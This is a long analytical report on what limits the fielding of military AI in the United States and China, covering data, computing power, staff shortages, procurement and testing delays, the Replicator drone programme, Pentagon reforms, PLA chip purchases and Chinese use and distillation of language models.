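CSET ran the survey months before ChatGPT appeared, so its results are dated. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computation used to train notable models doubles every five months. At that rate, it has grown more than a thousandfold since the survey. CSET also asked about research projects, where an idea that works once may be enough for a paper, whereas an armed force needs approved systems that work every day.

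Newer evidence gives computing power more weight, but it comes from studies of different questions. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what might limit AI that does its own research. Computing power came up in 11 of them and data in 5. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that public evidence does not establish how far computing power limits frontier research. Nobody seems to have repeated CSET's survey, although its questionnaire and analysis code are public. A repeat would be most useful if it surveyed people who build military systems.

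### Researchers and engineers

Armed forces need few model researchers of their own as long as they can buy finished models. They would need many more to train a frontier-sized model on secret data, as Stanley proposes, and ordinary consultancies could hardly supply them. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examined 403 firms that offer machine-learning advice and employ 3.27 million people in total. It estimated that only about 1,121 of those employees, or one in 2,900, were highly technical machine-learning researchers. The estimate is rough, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. For now, the evidence that a lack of researchers limits military AI is weak, though the dispute with Anthropic shows that armed forces can lose access to a company's model.

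The Pentagon has lost staff who might have adapted and connected models. Its civilian workforce fell 10.7 percent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to figures DefenseScoop (2026) reported from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The losses included about 7,600 information technology workers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*.

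The Pentagon chose to shrink its civilian workforce and expected its cuts to remove 5 to 8 percent of staff. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the department approved about 53,200 deferred resignations, in which employees agree to leave by a set date, and hired some 59,500 fewer people in 2025 than in recent years. Officials told GAO that the cuts had brought some benefits, such as better organisation, but had also strained capacity. It is unknown how many of the departing employees worked on AI. In 2023 GAO urged the Pentagon to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation is still open.

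Low pay makes it harder to replace those who left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* illustrates this with a hypothetical data science graduate rather than survey data. A technology firm offers her $145,000, while a Pentagon job advertisement lists $55,000, and she waits more than five weeks for a reply to her application. The advocacy group also cites interviews by the research organisation RAND, in which one recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than the law lets the government pay its senior executives.

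The pay gap matters less for engineers than it seems to, because the Pentagon can pay a contractor the market rate for the same work. Palantir built the first version of the Maven Smart System as a contractor. The gap does more harm in jobs that only a government employee is allowed to do.

### What have the hiring programmes delivered?

Tech Force, the American government's largest hiring programme for technologists, launched in December 2025 and places early-career engineers in government for two years. By 17 November 2026 about 500 were at work across all agencies, about half the goal of 1,000 for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is still about twice the 250 people hired in a year by the previous administration's AI Talent Surge, according to Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The count does not show how many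 joined the Pentagon or work on AI.

The delays came largely from the hiring process. In May, FedScoop reported that Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people but only 10 had started work. One official blamed lengthy onboarding, and another blamed the preference that hiring rules give to veterans. Applicants don't seem to be scarce either, at least for junior jobs. The Pentagon stopped taking applications for cyber apprenticeships early because more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Apprentices can't replace experienced engineers, but the government would gain little from more recruits if it leaves about 190 new hires waiting to start.

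War Force, the Pentagon's branch of Tech Force, began recruiting hundreds of engineers in July. It pays at least $125,776, which is much closer to the technology firm's offer, but the jobs last no more than two years. The Army has also commissioned a second group of technology executives as part-time advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*. They may give good advice, but they won't do the daily work of connecting software. Hegseth ordered special pay and talent programmes in January, but Americans for Responsible Innovation had seen none made public by about the middle of the year.

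### Troops who use AI

Armed forces have to train their own users, and some systems require more training than others. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use a guidance module in a day at most, while Maven's first analysts needed somebody to sit with them.

Some of the shortage comes from putting skilled people in the wrong jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2021 report that found that the services identified AI talent by word of mouth and put people with AI skills in non-technical posts. The Navy created a specialist career in robotics in 2024, but only sailors from seven existing specialties could transfer to it. The Army now has a career track for officers in AI and machine learning, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers too small for the force's needs. None of this shows how much more a unit would achieve with better-trained users, so the evidence that a lack of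 skilled people limits military AI is mixed.

### Buyers and testers

The evidence is strongest for the officials who buy and test AI. In interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five agencies covered, including the Pentagon, said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI. Buyers need these experts to work out what data and equipment a system requires, to compare bids and to check a supplier's work after the contract is signed.

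Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders. A Department of Homeland Security team buying software to detect unusual network activity reported delays because it lacked data scientists and cybersecurity experts. Maven's managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff about data rights, but still wanted more training on intellectual-property clauses.

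GAO examined only 13 purchases closely, four of them military, and its clearest examples of missing experts come from civilian purchases. But this shortage is harder to fill with contractors. The Pentagon is not allowed to contract out "inherently governmental" functions, which include awarding contracts. It can hire a company to run tests, as the Army has done, but somebody without a stake in the product still has to decide what the test should measure and notice if it is too easy.

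Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* similarly argues that without its own experts, the government will struggle to judge commercial models and keep control of systems it depends on. The group campaigns for hiring more of these experts, but its reasoning fits what the buyers told GAO.

A further audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to speed up the use of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled in February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, and the auditors found that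 staff shortages had held back further work. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each person in the division, though the military services do most of the work on their own systems.

The Pentagon's shortage is real but largely of its own making, so these vacancies don't show that qualified people are hard to find. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes officials telling GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during its reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they could have handled problems from that period better together. The Pentagon has accepted the recommendation to address the division's staffing needs but has not yet done so.

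### Can AI do the work instead?

AI now writes much of the software at leading technology companies, so an armed force may need fewer engineers than it did in 2022. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has argued that the department must "throw technology at the cyber problem" and use its skilled people more effectively (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the department created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of 2026. Many presumably came from staff who could not have written such software themselves.

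AI can do much of an engineer's routine work, such as writing code, converting data between formats and drafting test scripts. The Pentagon already expects new cybersecurity staff to work this way. Mark Gorak, who oversees resources for that workforce, wants to test applicants on realistic tasks with a deadline they can't meet without AI (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). But he also said he was short of 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000, so AI had not removed the shortage by November.

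AI does less to replace people who judge bids. A model can check a long bid against a list of requirements, but an official has to decide which requirements matter, and the model may come from one of the bidders. Somebody also has to design the tests and decide, for example, how many mines a mine detector can acceptably miss. Knowledge of the mission is often unwritten. Maven's analysts realized that a mark on the screen could hide a weapon, which an engineer or a model might have missed.

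*How much technical talent is there?* also reports a work trial for technical research on AI safety. Five of the eight companies invited to take part earned at least a conditional recommendation, but no AI model passed. The trial did not cover military purchasing, and its result may no longer hold because models have improved a good deal since. Two of the researchers interviewed about automating AI research thought AI could easily produce many ideas, but that telling good ones from bad was harder.

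Faster coding can also move the shortage to the testers. Suppose engineers finish 8 systems a month and testers can check 10, so military units receive 8. If AI doubles the engineers' output to 16, units receive 10, an increase of only a quarter, and 6 more systems join the testing queue every month. AI can speed up some testing too, but probably not the parts that need a ship at sea or an available test range. AI therefore eases the shortage of engineers, whom the Pentagon could already hire through companies, but adds work for the buyers and testers the Pentagon has to employ itself.

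## How much delay comes from buying, approving and testing?

Buying, approving and testing probably cause most of the delay in military AI that companies sell ready-made, such as office chatbots. They cause a smaller share of the delay in autonomous drones, which also need parts, factories and better technology. Some critics of the Pentagon go further and argue that it has enough data, computing power and skilled people, but that its own procedures keep it from using them. In the formula $Y=A\cdot F(D,C,T)$, they think $A$ is so low that adding to $D$, $C$ or $T$ would achieve little.

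### From a requirement to a trained unit

An American system normally goes through seven steps before a unit can use it. Some steps overlap and others repeat, so adding up the times below won't give the total time.

| Step | What has to happen | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A service states what the system must do | No general figure |
| Budget | The Pentagon requests money and Congress grants it | About 2 years from planning to spending |
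| Contract | Officials compare bids and choose a supplier | Up to 2 years under the standard rules |
| Authority to operate | Security officials approve the software for a network | 3 to 6 months or longer, sometimes 2 years |
| Testing | Testers check that it works in realistic conditions | 6 years for one helicopter drone |
| Integration | Engineers connect it to existing systems | Over 6 months to replace Claude |
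| Training | Troops learn to use it | Days or weeks for small drones, at least a year for large ones |

The contract figure comes from Department of Veterans Affairs officials interviewed for GAO's April audit, so military contracts may take more or less time. The times for testing and training come from Steckler.

The Pentagon can skip defining its requirements if it is in a hurry, but this may cause problems later. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new tools quickly. They then found that they could not make suppliers deliver weekly, because no contract required it.

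Budgeting also causes delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how offices rush to sign large development contracts so they don't lose the money to another programme. A programme can therefore start quickly with a weak plan and lose years later.

Security approval is the best-documented delay for software. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, says it takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. He cites no data for this, but the nearly seven months between the announcement of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and its first use are consistent with his estimate. Hegseth's January strategy allows 30 days.

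Such a delay matters more for AI than for a ship, because the product changes so quickly. If approval takes $a$ months and a supplier releases a new version every $m$ months, the newest approved version is on average

$$a+\frac{m}{2}$$

months old. With a new version every two months, users work with a seven-month-old model if approval takes six months, and with a two-month-old one if it takes one.

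Approval for one use also often doesn't carry over to another. According to Courtney, software that the Army has approved for its office network needs another assessment before soldiers can run it on devices in the field. He also gives the hypothetical example of a model that the Air Force has tested for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, it would not even have to read the Air Force's test results.

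Testing can take longest for expensive systems. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Part of those six years went to further development, so testing alone took less time. Ukraine has cut testing and approval for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which it can do because its drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the bad ones.

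Even an approved system may go unused. A defence official told Steckler that a warship captain put off installing an AI update in 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, because he was unsure about using the system in combat.

### What the buyers told the auditors

GAO's April audit is the most detailed public account of how American agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements. They sorted the problems that officials described into six areas: the shortage of experts, data rights, slow contracting, unclear requirements and contract terms, testing, and price.

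Data rights determine who may use a system's output. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a model that finds storm damage in aerial photographs, but had not secured the right to share its output with other agencies. The same agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This weakened testing, because the agency could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

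Officials said that no universal tests for AI exist and that models need repeated checks because their performance can decline. The Army refused an offer of targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Managers of Project Linchpin, the Army's programme for building and testing AI, said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the cost of the computers needed to run it.

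The auditors picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't represent government purchasing as a whole. The six areas come from interviews in which officials described their own difficulties. GAO did not measure how many months each problem added. The audit is good evidence that these problems are common, but it can't show that they outweigh a lack of data or computing power.

None of the four agencies with purchases in the sample, including the Pentagon, systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, and officials said they had to work out how to buy it on their own. The Pentagon has agreed to start keeping such records.

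### Replicator

The Replicator programme is the best-known American attempt to get around slow buying. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The programme still seemed on schedule in December 2024, when a senior official said "we're in good shape", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. By the deadline in August 2025, troops had received only hundreds, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is secret (The Washington Times, 2025).

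Two officials who worked on Replicator mostly blamed procedure when Steckler interviewed them. The programme had no budget of its own, which its founder, Kathleen Hicks, presented as a way to avoid new bureaucracy. But the money came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition.

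The Wall Street Journal's reporting, as Responsible Statecraft summarises it, points more to problems with the products. Some were unreliable, and some cost too much or took too long to make in the numbers required. Others were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could command many different drones at once.

The programme's defenders say that thousands more drones were on contract at the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, called it "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). If thousands were on order but only hundreds had arrived, manufacturers caused most of the remaining delay. However, the Pentagon may have signed many of those contracts late, in which case slow buying also contributed. The Pentagon told The Washington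 Times (2025) that Replicator has since moved to a new group under US Special Operations Command.

Both accounts are probably partly right. A separate budget and a single manager might have saved months, but the drone would still have been unfinished. The officials who blamed the services' procedures also had something to gain from doing so.

### Which barriers would a major war remove?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, with autonomous drones as his main case. He also judges what would happen to each if the United States fought a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

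| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough sensors and processors | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army's long attachment to the Apache–Shadow pairing | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator's divided management | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
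| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese parts | Output rises, but the worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Fire Scout's years of trials | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration complexities | Units received Replicator drones without guidance on using them | Remain difficult |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders still decide |

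By his account, a war would remove much of the political and bureaucratic delay, but factories still would not produce enough. Chinese products make up 90 percent of the American commercial drone market. American manufacturers also rely on China for batteries and rare earths, and China is on course to control the market for the simple chips that run motors and sensors. One manufacturer, an interested party, estimated that building a drone in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons are not allowed to contain Chinese components. Wages are a more solid reason for high costs, since comparable American workers earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones.

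These judgments are forecasts, and history only partly supports them. The United States set up a War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but the country had already spent two years supporting its allies. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In Iraq, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. A war that does not threaten the country itself may therefore leave much of the bureaucracy in place.

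Steckler chose drones partly because they are among the hardest applications. Decision-support software needs no motors or batteries, so a larger share of its delay should be institutional, and more of its delay should disappear in a major war.

### Does scarcity lead to better choices?

Ruzic blames institutions more firmly than Steckler does. He argues that rich armed forces can afford to pursue the most capable weapon and remove every risk before using it. A force under sanctions has to settle for something cheap that works now and improve it in use. On this view, more money, data or computing power could even do harm, because it lets the buyer avoid hard choices.

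His main comparison is between Western programmes that take five to ten years and adversaries who adapt in six to 18 months. But the first period runs from concept to deployment, while the second covers changes to an existing weapon. American firms can also change existing products quickly, as Skydio did after its drone failed in Ukraine.

He also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, and a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth of that. The result depends on the assumptions. If the munition succeeds only 10 percent of the time, it also costs $300,000 per target. If the Reaper destroys 1,000 targets over its life, it costs $30,000 per target, plus the price of its missiles. The Reaper also spends much of its time on surveillance, which this measure leaves out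 unless somebody puts a value on it.

His evidence that scarcity helped Russia comes mainly from the Lancet, a single successful weapon whose hit rate is claimed only by Russia. To test the theory, he would also need to look at poor or sanctioned forces whose weapons failed, of which there are presumably many. He acknowledges that a lack of critical technology or talent can make a force worse. His claim, which is narrower than his title suggests, is that pressure on time and cost helps but a shortage of inputs may not.

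He presents the American Replicator programme as a model of fielding within 18 to 24 months. He published this in August 2026, a year after the programme missed its target.

Ruzic is more convincing about feedback. A contract that fixes every requirement years ahead leaves little room for the quick changes that the Lancet's makers allow. But a rich force could also allow such changes, so the example is better evidence for flexible contracts than for scarcity.

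### Have the reforms since 2025 sped up fielding?

Little evidence so far shows that the reforms have sped up fielding, but it is too early to conclude that they have failed. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's slow process for approving requirements. The Pentagon also replaced its programme executive offices with "portfolio acquisition executives", who each control a group of related weapons. This addresses the kind of split that Replicator had with the Switchblade. A defence law passed in December lets these executives change or cancel projects within their portfolios.

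Steckler also sees drawbacks. The old requirements process was slow, but companies learned from it what the armed forces needed. The new executives also take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share. One office has had central control of the F-35 fighter since 2001, and the aircraft still ran more than a decade late.

For AI, the January strategy added the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules. Courtney points out that the board acts case by case, and only after something has been held up. It does not create a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has approved. The Pentagon does not appear to have published which rules the board has waived or how much time the waivers saved.

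In June 2026 GAO said it was too soon to see tangible results from the November changes. A month later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, longer than the year before, and forecast a further rise. This average is weak evidence about AI or the November changes, because most of these programmes are ships, aircraft and missiles that began years ago. Software can also be slow. In April the Space Force cancelled a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion.

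The same assessment gives better evidence on whether faster procedures are enough. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a rapid route for prototyping and fielding that is meant to take no more than five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it by 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and such programmes have often made limited progress since. The lighter procedure reduced their paperwork, but they still had to make the technology work.

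One recent success is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that copies the Iranian Shahed. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But the money came through a programme that began in 2022, so the later reforms don't explain much of this success. The design had also already worked in other countries' wars, which removed much of the technical risk.

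The evidence on AI software is mixed. With ChatGPT, the Pentagon missed its own 30-day limit by about six months, but it moved Maven off Claude fairly quickly. A clear answer would require a record of how long comparable AI systems took before and after the reforms, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Shortages that look like paperwork

A sceptic could object that "bureaucracy" is simply a name for whatever delay remains unexplained. Economists have this problem with productivity, which they calculate as the part of output that measured inputs don't account for. For military AI, the same calculation would be

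$$A=\frac{Y}{F(D,C,T)}$$

so any mistake in measuring an input ends up in $A$. Take again the invented force with 60 units of data, 100 of computing power and 80 of talent. The harmonic rule predicts an output of 76.6. If the force produces only 38.3, its organisation seems to work at half strength. Now suppose that half of its data turns out to have no usable labels. With 30 units of data, the rule predicts 53.7, and $A$ rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Nearly half of the apparent failure of organisation was a shortage of labelled data.

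A delay is institutional in the strict sense if changing a rule would shorten it with the same staff, data and equipment. Two examples are the delays caused by Replicator having two offices for one drone and by the Navy being free to ignore the Air Force's test results.

Other delays look institutional but come from a shortage of usable data or computing power. Even if the Navy had to accept another service's results, it might need to retrain the model or check it on its own recordings. Courtney notes that the services label and store their data differently, so engineers may have to convert it before testing can begin. The programme's schedule will then show a late test, although the cause is a lack of usable data. Similarly, a model's security approval may be held up because the network lacks approved hardware to run it.

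Staff shortages are probably the most common hidden cause. Most programmes in GAO's annual assessment reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most said that they were not refilling posts. MeriTalk's summary lists workforce problems among the reasons for slow delivery. A small loss of staff can cause a long delay in an office that is already busy. If applications arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a month and the office can process $\mu$ a month on average, a standard queueing model gives the average time an application spends there as

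$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

months. An office that can process 10 applications a month and receives 9 takes one month on average. If it loses 8 percent of its capacity, it can process 9.2 and the average rises to five months. No rule has changed, but applicants will complain about red tape. Cutting the number of forms would help them, and so would hiring one more reviewer.

Delays can also be wrongly blamed on shortages, since procedure creates some of the shortages described earlier. Staff can't reach data because its owners won't release it, and recruits wait months to start work. Interviews with officials don't reliably separate the two causes, because the people waiting can't see what is holding them up. The Pentagon could learn more by using its own records to count the days each new model waited for a reviewer, hardware, test data and a signature. It could start with the months between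 the announcement of ChatGPT and its release to staff.

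## Do the same inputs limit China's military?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has much the same problems with data, testing and coordination as the Pentagon, and more trouble getting advanced chips. There is less evidence than for the United States because no Chinese counterpart of GAO publishes audits. Most of it comes from journal articles, public requests for bids and news reports. These sources show what Chinese officers and engineers complain about and what military units want to buy, but they reveal very little about which systems work in the field.

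### A military without recent combat

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET report, reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those, and arms-industry engineers and civilian academics wrote most of the rest. Together, the 59 articles describe all four kinds of data shortage found in the United States. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has no recent combat recordings. Writers at a naval academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Others say that the services share data poorly and lose track of what they have. Labelling is also a problem, because nobody can be sure what a recording shows when the battle is confusing and the enemy uses decoys.

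Some of these authors doubt the obvious substitutes, exercises and simulation. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and simulations take a lot of time and money. Several authors recommend methods that need fewer examples, such as adapting a model trained on a similar problem. Others favor hiring commercial data firms.

By 2026 some units were collecting more data. PLA Daily's *“专属数据池”涵蓄智胜动能* (2026) describes a unit that built its own "data pool", partly from field recordings. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes a simulator that shows a fighter pilot flight data and a tactical assessment right after a virtual fight. Both are showcase stories in the military's own newspaper. The head of the PLA's Army Engineering University evidently thought much remained to be done, since he wrote that summer that the PLA must gather huge amounts of combat data, according to Сизов (2026),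 in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

China's supposed advantage, civilian data from a very large population, helps with only some military uses of AI because each application needs its own kind of data, as *Messier than Oil* argued. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some are for face recognition to guard military bases, and one of the surveillance requests specifies storage for five million faces. Civilian records are useful for such systems, but not for finding an American submarine.

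The PLA asked for algorithms that track objects by sonar and for data on underwater noise, temperature and salinity to help it find submarines. It also wanted to learn normal shipping patterns from the positions that ships broadcast. A navy can collect all of this in peacetime. The PLA's lack of combat experience therefore matters less for detecting ships near Taiwan than for predicting how an American fleet would fight. The United States has no recordings of such a fight either. It probably does have an advantage in data, especially since the war with Iran, but a smaller one than Hegseth suggests.

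### American chips and Chinese ones

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, count hundreds of times the PLA openly requested American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests don't prove that anyone delivered the chips. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, cites records of a completed purchase, which are stronger evidence.

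| Date | Buyer | American hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier with V100 or A100 chips | Request |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 H100 chips | Request |
| July 2025 | PLA buyer | A server with H20 chips | Request |
| October 2026 | University with deep PLA ties | H200 chips | Purchase |

Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a similar gap in the restrictions. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have also tried to get Nvidia chips, according to Сизов. Universities also do civilian research, so a purchase by one does not show that the chips serve a military project.

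The quantities in the requests are small. Ten million core hours would keep about 1,100 processor cores, or roughly ten large servers, busy for a year. Sixteen H100s fill two servers. By the earlier estimate, about 20 H100s could have handled the average load of the Pentagon's wartime agents. Purchases of this size are hard to stop, and they may be enough for a laboratory. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate the PLA's total use of American chips.

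Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. He wants to sell more chips to China, but he is partly right, because many of the requests require domestic technology. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a private company, 100 Trust, that appears to have won defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi for AI hardware. Its computers run mainly on Huawei's processors.

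Even so, some units ask for Nvidia chips by name, although official policy favours Chinese products and American law forbids many of the sales. They would probably not take that trouble if they had a good substitute. Some laboratories may just prefer the Nvidia software they already know, but these requests are still better evidence of a shortage than an official's complaint would be.

The chip shortage may hurt the PLA more through its effect on China's AI companies than through its effect on the PLA's own purchases. In China, as in the United States, companies train most large models. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that fewer chips for these companies would eventually weaken the PLA's AI. Their inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much worse any Chinese military system became because a company lacked chips.

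### Military uses of DeepSeek

The PLA gets many of its language models from commercial developers, much as the Pentagon does. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so the PLA does not face the risk that the Pentagon ran with Anthropic. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick describe this request as well as others in which the PLA sought DeepSeek for propaganda, practising cyberattacks and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

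DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was close to a natural experiment, because a capable Chinese model suddenly became available to every military unit. Within months, dozens of procurement notices appeared for tools built on it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This suggests that the lack of a suitable model had been holding back some projects. But dozens is few for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, and the notices don't show whether anyone used the finished tools.

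PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some claim it is small enough to run on a drone. The main models, R1 and V3, each have 671 billion parameters and would fill the memory of about nine H100s, so the claim can only be true of much smaller versions with weaker reasoning. Experts at an artillery academy acknowledge that R1 is too large for small vehicles but recommend the "more compact" V3, which is the same size. Sceptics make more believable complaints about unstable results, overly aggressive choices of targets, and tests on samples too small to support firm conclusions.

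### Did China copy its models from American ones?

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". It partly replaces computing power with data, since an answer that took a lot of computing power to produce can be reused repeatedly as a training example. The Chinese military uses distillation itself. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. In one case, a military intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could do such work inside military networks.

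Some examples in the Reuters report do not involve copying an American model. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image model to fit on a drone. The Academy of Military Sciences used it to shrink a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not say that either model learned from an American one, and engineers everywhere shrink their own models this way. These two cases show how the PLA copes with small processors, which American drones also need.

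In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. They also warned that the resulting models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks.

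China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reports a similar answer from the foreign ministry. Neither reply amounts to a denial that the companies trained on answers from American models.

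The American advisory has problems too, because some of its dates don't fit as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Ten billion tokens would be 0.05 percent of the 20 trillion assumed earlier for training a large model. The companies must therefore have done most of the training on other text, which takes many chips. But a small number of good examples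 can improve a finished model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a university team that used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to train a large Alibaba model further.

Procurement records show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models. The evidence that these models owe their ability mainly to American ones is weaker, because only the agencies' statements support it. Even a perfect copy of an American model would lack whatever that model never learned, such as the sonar signature of an American submarine.

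### Fast prototypes and weak testing

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces. The policy's admirers believe it gets products from the factory to the army quickly. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* summarises an essay in which the three CSET researchers contrast Chinese subsidies for such work with the "glacial pace" of American buying. Many of the PLA's requests do give suppliers only three to six months to deliver.

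That figure covers only the time from contract to delivery, mostly for small projects that Probasco and colleagues think are prototypes. It leaves out approval, integration and training. Palantir also built its pilot of the Maven Smart System in about six months, and the slow steps came afterwards. The PLA's requests contain no information about those steps in China.

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. But across all military AI, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still lead. It found 2,857 contract awards to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024, and 1,222 of those organisations won only one. The PLA is clearly trying many suppliers, though many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old.

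Chinese authors think less highly of the coordination than foreign admirers do. In Bresnick's articles, they complain that developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards for data, algorithms or unmanned vessels, so systems may not fit together. They also say that tests are expensive and that China lacks standards for testing military AI. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for rigorous, combat-oriented testing in July 2026. Testing apparently still concerned him, but a leader's call for better tests is only weak evidence that the existing ones are bad.

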